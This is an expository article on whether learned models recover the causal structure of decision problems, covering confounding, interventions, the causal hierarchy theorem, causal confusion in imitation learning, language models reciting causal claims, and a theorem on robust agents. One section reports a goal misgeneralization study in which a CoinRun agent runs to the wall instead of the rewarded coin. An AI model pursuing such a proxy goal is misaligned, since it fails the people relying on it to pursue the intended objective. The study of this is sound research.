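# Whether learned models capture the causal structure of a decision problem

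## What it means for a model to capture the causal structure of a decision

A decision problem consists of a choice of action, the information available when choosing, the variables that affect the outcome, and a measure of how good the outcome is. Its causal structure is the set of direct influences among those variables. Many AI systems now recommend or take actions based on what they learned from data, which can include both what an action causes and what merely tends to accompany it. Researchers disagree over how much of the causal structure such training recovers. This matters in practice because choosing by effects and choosing by correlations can lead to opposite actions, even in a problem with three variables.

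### A clinic whose records mislead

Half of the patients at a clinic have a severe form of some disease and half have a mild form. The doctors can tell which is which, and they treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Mild patients recover 95% of the time with treatment and 90% of the time without it. For severe patients the rates are 60% and 40%. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate in both groups, and raises it most among the severe. The records of 2,000 patients, if they match these rates exactly, look like this:

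| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 540 of 900 recover (60%) | 95 of 100 recover (95%) | 635 of 1,000 recover (63.5%) |
| Untreated | 40 of 100 recover (40%) | 810 of 900 recover (90%) | 850 of 1,000 recover (85%) |

If the clinic treated everyone, 600 of the 1,000 severe patients and 950 of the 1,000 mild ones would recover, which is 77.5% overall. If it treated no one, 65% would recover, so treatment raises recovery by 12.5 percentage points. Someone who reads only the right-hand column will conclude that treatment lowers recovery by 21.5 points. A system that learned the recorded association perfectly from unlimited data would still withhold a treatment that helps both groups.

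The reversal occurs because severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Severe illness prompts the doctors to treat and lowers the chance of recovery, so the treated group includes many people who were likely to do badly anyway.

A harmful drug can also look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) constructs a population in which 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, although giving the drug to everyone would save only 25% and giving it to no one would save 40%. Doctors in this example prescribe the drug mostly for a symptom that only patients with a natural resistance to the disease show, and the drug harms everyone else. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes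 a more extreme case, a clinic where nobody who receives the better of two treatments recovers, because the doctors reserve it for the oldest fifth of patients, whom neither treatment can help.

### Graphs, interventions and the adjustment formula

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every other variable it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The clinic's graph needs three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, and treatment → recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If a node is added for the patient's immune response, the path from treatment to recovery may have to pass through it.

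A causal model consists of the graph together with the probability of each variable given its parents. With S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery, the clinic's model is

P(S, T, R) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(R | S, T).

The first factor is the even split between severe and mild cases, the second is the rate at which doctors treat them (90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones), and the third is the set of four recovery rates. The model becomes causal only with an added claim about what happens when someone intervenes. Without that claim, the order of the factors has no causal meaning, since probability theory allows the same joint distribution to be factored in other orders too.

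An intervention, written do(T = 1), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, while every other mechanism keeps working as before. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) contrast this with conditioning on an observed value, which narrows attention to a subset of cases without changing the system. In their example, ice cream sales rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather increases both, so shutting every ice cream shop would not affect crime.

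Graphically, an intervention deletes the arrows into the variable that somebody sets. The algebraic counterpart is the truncated factorisation formula, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use as the test of whether a network of probabilities counts as causal at all:

P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable outside X, if v agrees with x, and 0 otherwise.

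Here v is a full assignment of values, X is the set of variables under intervention, and paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. In practice one writes out the ordinary factorisation and strikes out the factor for whatever one has set. If the clinic treats everyone, P(T | S) disappears, because the doctors' habits no longer matter, and P(S) × P(R | S, T = 1) remains. Summing over the two values of severity gives the adjustment formula:

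P(R | do(T)) = Σₛ P(R | T, S = s) × P(S = s).

For treatment the sum is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.775, and for no treatment it is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.65. These answers are correct and require only the recorded table. The misleading figure of 63.5% comes from using the same recovery rates but weighting them by the shares of severe and mild cases among treated patients, 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1. Adjustment replaces those shares with the shares in the whole population. This is valid because two conditions hold under the intervention. Treating people does not change how many arrived severely ill, and a patient of given severity responds to treatment in the same way whoever ordered it. Pearl and colleagues note that the second condition can fail, since a drug may work differently for a patient who has to take it against her religious objections.

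An equivalent form of the formula shows what data it requires. It weights each treated patient by the inverse of the probability that the doctors would treat someone of that severity. The 100 treated mild patients then stand for 1,000, and so do the 900 treated severe patients, which gives 950 + 600 recoveries in 2,000, or 77.5% again. If the doctors had never treated a mild case, the calculation would require dividing by zero, and we could not learn from any number of records what treatment does for mild patients. A randomised trial needs no such adjustment because a coin toss decides who gets treatment, so there is no arrow from severity to treatment and the raw comparison is already the causal one.

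Adjusting for severity is right here only because severity comes before treatment. If the clinic had instead recorded each patient's condition a week after the doctors' decision, treatment would influence severity and not the reverse, yet the table could hold the same 2,000 entries. Treatment would then have no parents, so there would be nothing to adjust for. The effect of treating everyone would be the unadjusted 63.5% against 85%, and the clinic should stop treating. Pearl and colleagues make the same point with a blood pressure reading at the end of a drug study. Nothing in the table distinguishes the two situations, so the direction of the arrow has to come from other information, in this case when the clinic took the measurement.

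### The decision as a diagram

So far, doctors have chosen the treatment and someone else has observed. When a system must itself choose, treatment becomes a decision rather than one more variable to explain. The usual way to draw this is a causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines as a directed graph without loops and with three kinds of nodes. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent facts about the environment. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent what the agent sets. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent how well things turned out. An arrow into a chance or utility node is a causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Decision analysts used influence diagrams long before this, but the arrows in those diagrams did not in general have the causal meaning that a causal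 influence diagram requires.

In the clinic example, severity and recovery are chance nodes and treatment is the decision. Utility is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if the patient received treatment. This penalty, equivalent to ten percentage points in the chance of recovery, makes the choice less one-sided. An information link runs from severity to treatment if the decision-maker can see severity, as the doctors could, but a system that works from a stripped-down record might not be able to.

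A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each observation. Regret is the expected utility that a policy loses compared with the best available one. If the system sees severity, its best policy is to treat only severe patients, because treatment takes away 10 points of utility and gives severe patients 20 but mild patients only 5. That policy has an expected utility of 0.70. Treating everyone yields 0.675, a regret of 0.025. If severity is hidden, the choice is between treating everyone and treating no one, and treating everyone is better, at 0.675 compared with 0.65. Severity is then part of the context, the unobserved facts that determine the agent's situation and therefore the right action. A system that relied on the raw association would compare 0.535 with 0.85, treat no one, and incur a regret of 0.025, even though it had made no false predictions about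 the records.

Richens and Everitt define a policy's expected utility with the do-operator, so the policy replaces whatever used to determine the action. Evidential decision theorists reject this approach and weigh outcomes by their ordinary conditional probability given the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with the evidential rule using the example of Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and 12% of the others, so under the evidential rule she should abstain, although bananas do her no harm. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 26% whether or not she eats a banana, so she has no reason to abstain. Defenders of the evidential rule reply that an agent who knows she is deliberating may no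 longer believe that the deficiency drives her choice, and that without this belief the evidential and interventional rules agree.

Likewise, in the clinic, if a system has replaced the doctors and its choices do not depend on severity, its prescription is not evidence that the patient is severely ill. An agent that treats its own action as evidence about the context makes an error called self-delusion.

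All of this presupposes that the world in which the system acts resembles the one in which it learned. A distribution shift is a change between training and use in how the data are generated, and researchers often model it as an intervention on some part of the causal model. Two shifts in the clinic have quite different consequences:

- *The patients change.* A milder strain spreads, and the share of severe cases drops from a half to a tenth. With severity hidden, treating everyone now yields 0.815 and treating no one 0.85, so the best policy flips. The switch occurs when severe cases make up a third of the total. A system with the causal model can work this out by changing one factor, P(S), and keeping the others.
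- *The doctors change.* They begin to treat by coin toss. The disease and the drug are what they were, and so is the best policy, but recorded recovery jumps to 77.5% among the treated and falls to 65% among the untreated. A predictor fitted to the old records now fails on both groups.

Interventions do not naturally represent every shift. Richens and Everitt give as examples changes in which variables exist and selection effects on which cases enter the data.

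Shifts also expose a fault that training can hide. Suppose the clinic puts severe cases in the east ward. The ward then predicts what the doctors will do and how the patient will fare but causes neither, so it is a spurious correlate. A system trained to imitate the doctors might learn to rely on the ward instead of severity, an error called causal confusion. It would still match the doctors closely until the clinic began assigning beds at random.

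### Three levels of question

Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-operator, sorted causal questions into three levels, which he called the ladder of causation. The clinic example includes a question at each level.

*Association* concerns what we can infer from an observation. For example, we can read directly from the table that a patient whose record shows treatment has a 63.5% chance of recovery.

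*Intervention* concerns what an action would do, such as how likely recovery would be if the clinic treated everyone. That probability is 77.5%, and finding it requires either a trial or both the table and the graph.

*Counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. One example is whether a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. If a perfect trial showed that 60% of severe patients recover with treatment and 40% without it, the probability that she would have recovered could still be anywhere from one third to one. It is one third if treatment never harms anybody. In that case 40% of patients recover regardless, 20% recover only with treatment, and 40% never recover, so treatment would have helped a third of the 60% who fail to recover untreated. The probability is one if 60%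 recover only with treatment and 40% recover only without it, because then everyone who fails to recover untreated would have recovered with treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives bounds of this sort for a worker with lung cancer who wants to show in court that asbestos caused it.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, or up to a stated ambiguity. The patient's chance is not identifiable from trials. Determining it requires a structural causal model, which replaces each conditional probability with a function of the variable's parents and of background factors specific to the individual. One then infers the patient's background factors from what happened to her, changes the equation for treatment, and recomputes the outcome.

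Information at one level of Pearl's causal hierarchy can answer questions at lower levels, but generally not at higher ones. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled its price. The shop cannot work this out from sales data alone, because customers would react to the new price. Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that data from one level almost always leave the levels above undetermined. Moving up a level therefore requires assumptions, and Beretta (2026) observes in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that these become stronger at higher levels and that many cannot be tested directly.

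The boundary between the upper two levels is disputed. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which makes the two levels hard to separate. According to *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), Pearl answered that they differ strongly in a technical sense; the paper itself questions the boundary and draws it lower. Some difference remains wherever the line is drawn. In the clinic example, a trial can establish the effect of treating everyone but not what would have happened to the one patient. The dispute matters less for choosing a policy, because expected utility under a policy is an interventional quantity, so an agent that wants low regret usually needs only the second level. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee discuss exceptions in which an agent's first inclination carries information about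 the situation that the agent can use before acting on that inclination.

### Three senses of "capture"

Suppose a trained system now runs the clinic without seeing each patient's severity, and it chooses well, treating everyone when half the patients are severe and no one when a tenth are. Whether it has captured the causal structure of the decision depends on which of three things we mean by that.

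In one sense, a system captures the causal structure of a decision if an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the system's choices. If the clinic's system switches between treating and not treating when the share of severe cases is exactly one third, the observer can infer that treating a severe patient gains, net of cost, twice what treating a mild patient loses. Enough observations of this kind, under enough different shifts, can determine a whole causal model. Richens and Everitt use this sense when they argue that robust agents must have learned a causal model, and they apply it to agents that do not explicitly reason with one. This sense does not require any particular internal mechanism, so a lookup table with the right action for every possible mix of patients would qualify, although no part of it computes an effect.

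A more demanding reading requires the system to represent the causal structure internally and use it. The system would need internal states that represent severity and treatment strength, and changing those states would have to change its choices in the way the causal model implies. The lookup table does not meet this requirement. Behaviour alone cannot establish this kind of capture, so testing for it requires intervening on the system's internals. The term "world model" can fit either reading because it covers anything a system has learned that lets one predict how its environment responds to actions, regardless of where or how that knowledge is stored.

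Capturing the causal structure could also mean being able to state it. A language model asked why treated patients do worse in the records may answer that doctors treat the sickest people first. That explanation may have appeared many times in its training text, and the same model could still choose to withhold the treatment when given the raw records. Conversely, a controller that outputs only "treat" or "do not treat" can be right under every shift without being able to explain anything.

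People who disagree about whether training recovers causal structure often mean different things by it. A proof that one can rebuild a causal model from an agent's policies does not show that the agent reasons causally internally, and a high score on causal questions in plain English is weak evidence about how the same system would act when treating a patient.

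## The view that training on recorded data yields correlations

Pearl (2018) makes the best-known case against learning causal structure from data in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*. He argues that current machine learning typically operates at the level of association, because it fits a function to recorded data, and no amount of passive observation reveals the effect of an intervention. He anticipates the objection that deep learning does more than fit curves, since engineers test on held-out data and guard against overfitting. He answers that "the nature of our objective function does not matter", because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside it, stays at the level of association.

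This claim is about the information in recorded data and isn't specific to neural networks. A bigger network or a better loss function can extract more of that information, but the data may not include information about an action's effect.

### Two graphs that fit one table

Suppose a plant logs once an hour whether a valve is open (X = 1) and whether the pressure is high (Y = 1). After 1,000 hours the log looks like this:

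| | Pressure high | Pressure normal |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 400 | 100 |
| Valve closed | 100 | 400 |

One engineer believes that opening the valve (X = 1) raises the pressure (Y = 1), so X → Y. Her model has P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2. Her colleague believes that an automatic controller opens the valve when the pressure rises, so Y → X. His model has P(Y = 1) = 0.5, P(X = 1 | Y = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | Y = 0) = 0.2. Both models give an open valve with high pressure a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and they also agree on the other three combinations of valve state and pressure, so more data from the same log could not favour either model.

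Two models can fit the same recorded data but predict different effects of turning a valve. If the model has the valve setting X causing the pressure Y, the factor P(Y | X) still holds after the intervention. If it has the pressure causing the valve setting, the intervention removes the factor P(X | Y) and doesn't change the pressure.

| Chance of high pressure | If X → Y | If Y → X |
|---|---|---|
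| In hours when the log shows the valve closed | 20% | 20% |
| If somebody closes the valve | 20% | 50% |
| If somebody opens the valve | 80% | 50% |

An operator who wants lower pressure should close the valve if she is right, and would achieve nothing by it if he is.

The log does limit how large the effect of opening the valve could be. The valve was open for 500 hours, with high pressure in 400 of them and normal pressure in 100. The pressure in those hours would presumably have been the same if somebody had opened the valve on purpose. For the 500 hours with a closed valve, the log does not show what the pressure would have been with the valve open. The chance of high pressure is therefore between 0.4 and 0.9 with the valve held open and, by the same reasoning, between 0.1 and 0.6 with it held closed. Opening the valve could make high pressure up to 80 percentage points more likely or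 up to 20 points less likely. For two yes-or-no variables, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so a table like this one cannot establish even the direction of an effect without further assumptions.

A lack of correlation does not reliably show that there is no causal effect, either. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover. The treatment may be useless, but the same records would arise if a quarter of all patients recover only when treated and the people who assign treatment happen to leave all of them untreated. In that case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

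### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are the rule. In their terms, a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy collapses to a lower one, relative to a given causal model, if every model that agrees with the given model on all lower-level facts also agrees with it on all higher-level facts. If intervention collapsed to association, anyone who knew the correlations perfectly could work out every effect. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse, in the sense that the models with any collapse form a set of measure zero when models that agree on every counterfactual count as one.

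"Almost never" here means that if the true model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. Exceptions still exist. For example, if X is a fair coin toss and Y copies X, experimental results determine every counterfactual about the pair.

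That exception applies only to the upper two levels. Intervention never collapses to association, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves. For any proposed model, the proof constructs a rival that fits the same records but differs in the effects of intervention. If some observed variable affects another in the proposed model, the rival has a single hidden variable that sets all the observed ones in the recorded proportions, so none of them affects another. If no observed variable affects another, the rival adds an effect that leaves the records unchanged. For example, some untreated patients who did not recover would have recovered with treatment.

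Greater capacity does not help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that for any structural causal model, some model built from neural networks matches it at all three levels, but that the hierarchy theorem also applies to these networks. A network can therefore represent the true causal model, but training it to match the observations does not favor that model over others that fit equally well.

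The theorem applies to a learner that has observations and no causal assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it does not prove causal inference impossible in general. Knowing the graph can be enough, as it was for the clinic. A weaker assumption, faithfulness, sometimes recovers part of the graph. Under faithfulness, every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose heat and voltage both make a machine fail but do not influence each other. They are then independent in the full record but correlated among the failures, and under faithfulness only arrows that point into failure fit this pattern. The valve log has only two variables, and they are correlated, so there is no independence from which to infer the graph. Pearl notes the same problem in a graph with treatment, recovery and a measured common cause. Every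 pair of variables has an arrow between them, so no data could confirm or refute the graph.

A trained system might still acquire the right assumptions, perhaps from its architecture or the variety of its data, but finding out whether it does requires experiments.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports the founding experiments. They concern behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw, and then acts on its own predictions. In the paper's main example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees both the dashboard and the road can learn to brake when the light is on, in which case it predicts the driver's actions well but drives badly. A second network drives well because the dashboard is masked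 out and it has to attend to pedestrians.

To test this, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. Two were simulated control problems, MountainCar (driving a weak car out of a valley) and Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop). The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small number on the screen showed the previous action. They also trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks with the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did as well. In Pong, the network with the previous action played worse than the one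 without it, even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in figures that Wang and colleagues had published for driving in a realistic video game. There the additional input was the car's own recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
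| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary considerably between runs (±5.72 and ±2.55), but all three driving measures give the same ranking, which is the reverse of the ranking by the prediction measure.

A hypothetical example shows how more information can make a policy worse. Suppose a demonstration has 10,000 frames, and the driver brakes in 50 stretches of 20 frames each. The current action differs from the previous one only where a stretch begins or ends, which is 100 frames. A policy that copies the previous action is right 99% of the time, while one that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 2% of frames is right 98% of the time, so training favours copying. A network could combine the two cues, but once copying accounts for 99% of the frames, only the remaining 100 train it to use the view of the road. When the copying policy drives, it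 starts without braking and then repeats its own previous action, so it never brakes.

The previous situation and action are confounders. They influence what the dashboard shows now and, through the state of the road, also predict what the driver does next. Replacing the expert with the imitator changes how actions are chosen, so the light no longer predicts the right action, although the pedestrian still does.

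Statistical methods for finding causes in passive data did not help. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the spurious input carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures dropped to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so a standard algorithm would have classified none of the three as a cause. Faithfulness fails here because the past fully determines the present state, which therefore adds no information. Such determinism is common in control problems.

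Their remedy was to intervene. They trained one network to act under any mask over its inputs, where each mask represents a guess about which inputs cause the expert's actions. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ guesses. They then ran the policy under various masks, recorded the total reward of each run, and fitted a linear regression to see which inputs helped. In a variant, they looked for situations where the masked policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do. Both versions found the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper, and the version that ran the policies needed only tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a rival method that learns by acting in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, though the additional input did not noticeably harm it. On the Atari games, running the policies clearly improved play, but asking the expert did not work.

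The remedy also requires each input to represent a single variable. Mixing MountainCar's inputs with a random rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 for the version of the remedy that runs policies, and from −140 to −165 for the version that asks the expert.

Later work found less demanding interventions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, needed neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. They varied the starting state of each demonstration and masked an input if no part of that state was statistically related to both the input and the expert's subsequent actions. Under their assumptions, this never removes a true cause. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, encountered the problem with a real robot arm learning to make coffee. When a bowl always stood beside the cup in the demonstrations,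 the arm could learn to reach for the place next to the bowl, and then failed once the bowl was gone. To fix this, the researchers had the human teacher mark the objects that mattered and describe them in words, which supplies the causal information from outside the recorded actions.

### Causes that the record omits

In all of these cases the imitator could see what the expert was responding to. Matters are worse when it cannot. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of hidden variable, with airline tickets as the example. The people who set profit margins know about seasons and events that the data omit. Ticket prices also move with operating costs, which are missing from the data too and which the experts did not know when they set the margin. If the recorded action is the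 expert's choice plus such noise, then cloning learns

E[action | history] = E[expert's choice | history] + E[noise | history].

The last term is not zero, because the noise has also influenced the states in the history. It would remain even with unlimited data. To remove it, Shao and colleagues use only the older part of the history as a source of variation, assuming that noise from long enough ago is independent of current noise. They also assume that the noise adds to the action. They point out that the expert's policy generally cannot be identified without assumptions of this kind.

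*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how badly such correlations can mislead an imitator. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard the goal is to reach. Because the compass reading depends on both orientation and wind, orientation and wind are correlated among moments with the same reading, even if they are otherwise independent. An imitator that uses the compass learns this spurious correlation and steers into walls when the wind changes. Methods that ignored causal structure had a success rate near zero across the test tasks. The paper's two new methods, which leave out the compass and keep inputs such as position and joint angles, averaged 90% of the expert's success rate.

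Even with the right inputs, plain cloning fell short of the expert because small errors accumulated. It reached 88.9% of expert performance in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% with a humanoid robot. The experiment also favours the causal methods, because the researchers designed the confounding and gave the methods the causal diagram. It shows how strong hidden confounding affects an imitator, but does not measure how often real demonstrations contain it.

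### The coin at the end of the level

A system that acts for itself during training can fail in a similar way, even though Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, at the level of intervention. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such a failure in CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, during training, but lay at a random accessible spot in the test.

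The trained agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored it. Most of the apparent success was therefore accidental, and the rest may reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

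Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent had learned to seek by making the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The part of the system that estimates future reward had instead learned to associate reward with the wall. Across 950 images, it gave high values to positions near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

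The agent chose its own actions, so it could learn what jumping and running do. But it could not move the coin, and nobody moved it for the agent. Touching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, just as the two engineers' models produced the same log. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the agent could find coins anywhere in a level even when the training coins were spread over only the last fifth.

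### Causal parrots

Language models complicate the argument because the text they learn from includes statements about causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, since the training data may contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. For example, a learner could infer that altitude affects temperature from many temperature readings, or read it in Wikipedia.

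"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" defines a meta model as a causal model whose observational distribution answers interventional questions about another model. Its example is the correlation of 0.791 between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel laureates per head, which presumably arises because wealth increases both. If a text contains the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates, a reader can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and so learns that handing out chocolate would not produce more laureates. The reader has only observed the text, but has learned the effect of an intervention on the countries.

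Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training text and giving it minimises the training error. Such a model would recite causal knowledge without having any of its own. They tested four models with questions about everyday physics, with chains such as "A causes B, B causes C, does A cause C?", and with similar chains in ordinary or made-up words:

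| Correct answers | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics (36 questions) | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| Chains of letters (20) | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chains of words (15) | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered every letter-chain question correctly. In some set-ups, the examples also led Luminous and OPT to give the same answer to every question, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 75% on the letter chains. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 did well because its training data included an earlier version of their questions, though they could not confirm this. All four models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores.

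The conjecture remains untested. Proving it would require finding the causal facts in the training text and showing that they were the best answers by the training objective, and Zečević and colleagues consider both steps close to infeasible. One of their own results is in tension with the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about the invented things "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". Since no reference text describes these things, GPT-4 must have applied a general rule about chains of causes, unless it had already seen those very questions.

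They also define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from. They therefore concede that a language model that has read about chocolate and wealth has interventional knowledge, just as it would after reading the report of an experiment. Their remaining argument is that such knowledge is limited. A model that depends on what people have written will repeat their mistakes, and it will have no interventional knowledge about a valve in a plant that nobody has described.

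### When observation equals intervention

The main reply to this view is that in many decision problems, the correlations in the data match the causal effects. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) makes this argument for an agent that predicts the results of its actions. An ordinary predictive model can learn the right interventional distribution from logged data if the agent takes into account its action and the full state, nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions and states.

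The derivation is short. Let S be everything on record before the action, A the action and Y the outcome. If the recorded action depended only on S and on chance events that have no other bearing on Y, then

P(s, a, y) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(y | s, a).

Setting the action strikes out the middle factor, which leaves P(s, y | do(a)) = P(s) × P(y | s, a). The action cannot change what came before it, so P(s | do(a)) is still P(s), and dividing by it gives

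P(y | do(a), s) = P(y | s, a).

A predictor learns the right-hand side. P(a | s) must be above zero in every situation that matters, as with the clinic's adjustment.

Now suppose there is also a hidden variable U. The two quantities become

P(y | s, a) = Σᵤ P(y | s, a, u) × P(u | s, a)

P(y | do(a), s) = Σᵤ P(y | s, a, u) × P(u | s).

They differ only in the weights. They agree if the recorded action carried no information about U beyond what S gives, or if U makes no difference to the outcome. In the clinic's case, U is severity, and this difference in weights produced the misleading 63.5%.

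None of this contradicts the hierarchy theorem, because "nothing hidden drives both" is itself a causal assumption. But it does weaken Pearl's conclusion, because the assumption only has to be true of the world, and nobody has to build it into the learner. Where it holds, a network with no notion of cause can still predict the effects of actions correctly.

The reply also divides the evidence in this section into two groups. The brake light and the coin are failures of coverage. The imitator had access to everything the driver responded to, and everything that mattered in the game was visible, but the data rarely or never separated the cause from the feature that accompanied it. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of levels largely fixed the error without any causal methods. The airline prices and the disturbed compass are failures of the other condition. More data of the same kind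 would not correct the error in these two cases, and only they illustrate the problem that the hierarchy theorem describes.

Recording more variables does not always bring S closer to complete, since recording the compass made matters worse while orientation and wind were missing. In a task with many steps, the condition on S has to hold at every step. An agent that feeds its own past actions back into a model of someone else's behaviour risks self-delusion.

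Madapathi tested the reply on simulated systems of 10 variables. In the training data, each action set a randomly chosen variable to a random value, so no hidden cause could influence the actions. A planner then used each learned model to avoid unsafe actions. A score of 0 matches a planner with the true model, and a score of 1 matches a planner that ignores the effects of its actions. On actions covered by the training data, a model with explicit causal structure scored 0.25 and the best model without it scored 0.31, a difference within the noise. When the planner had to set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the model without causal structure fell behind, scoring 0.28 against 0.18.

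Of the two conditions, coverage is easier to check. An engineer can look for gaps by counting how often each action occurs in each kind of situation, but counting can't reveal a missing confounder, because the records look the same with or without one. Expert demonstrations are likely to violate both conditions. Good doctors and drivers rarely take the wrong action, so the records contain few examples of its consequences. They also often act on things they notice but nobody writes down.

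## The view that an agent robust to change must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt start with an agent that already makes good decisions after its environment changes in many different ways, rather than asking what a learner could extract from a set of records. They prove that one could reconstruct the environment's causal model from this agent's decisions. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works or was trained, so it applies to any neural network that makes good decisions under those changes.

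### What the theorem assumes

An agent makes a single decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. An observer knows what the variables are and what the agent values, but not how the variables affect one another. She can tell the agent about a change in the environment and see which policy it adopts. She never inspects the agent's internals or measures the variables.

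Each change is a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Examples include fixing a variable at a constant, moving an object three steps to the left and swapping yes for no. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because a more general one can presuppose part of the causal structure. For example, if the valve in the plant already depended on the pressure, nobody could make the pressure depend on the valve, because the arrows would form a loop.

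The observer can also announce a mixture, in which one of several local interventions occurs, each with a stated probability, and she can hide some of the agent's usual inputs. Mixtures make the premise very demanding. The observer can produce any joint distribution over the environment's variables by fixing them all at chosen values with chosen probabilities, and the agent has to choose well under every such distribution.

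The decision must not affect any variable that in turn affects utility. Image classification meets this condition, because the label a system chooses does not alter the picture. The condition fails in the clinic example, because treatment affects utility partly through recovery.

Another condition, domain dependence, requires that the optimal policy differ between at least two distributions over the environment. If one decision were best in all circumstances, an agent could cope with every change by always making that decision, without knowing anything about the environment. The set of variables must also include every common cause of any two of them, although the agent need not observe every variable. Each variable must have finitely many possible values.

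According to the theorem, under these conditions the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and its probabilities for almost all decision problems. This covers every variable that affects utility, directly or through other variables, including those that matter only because the agent sees them, such as a harmless symptom that tells a doctor which disease a patient has.

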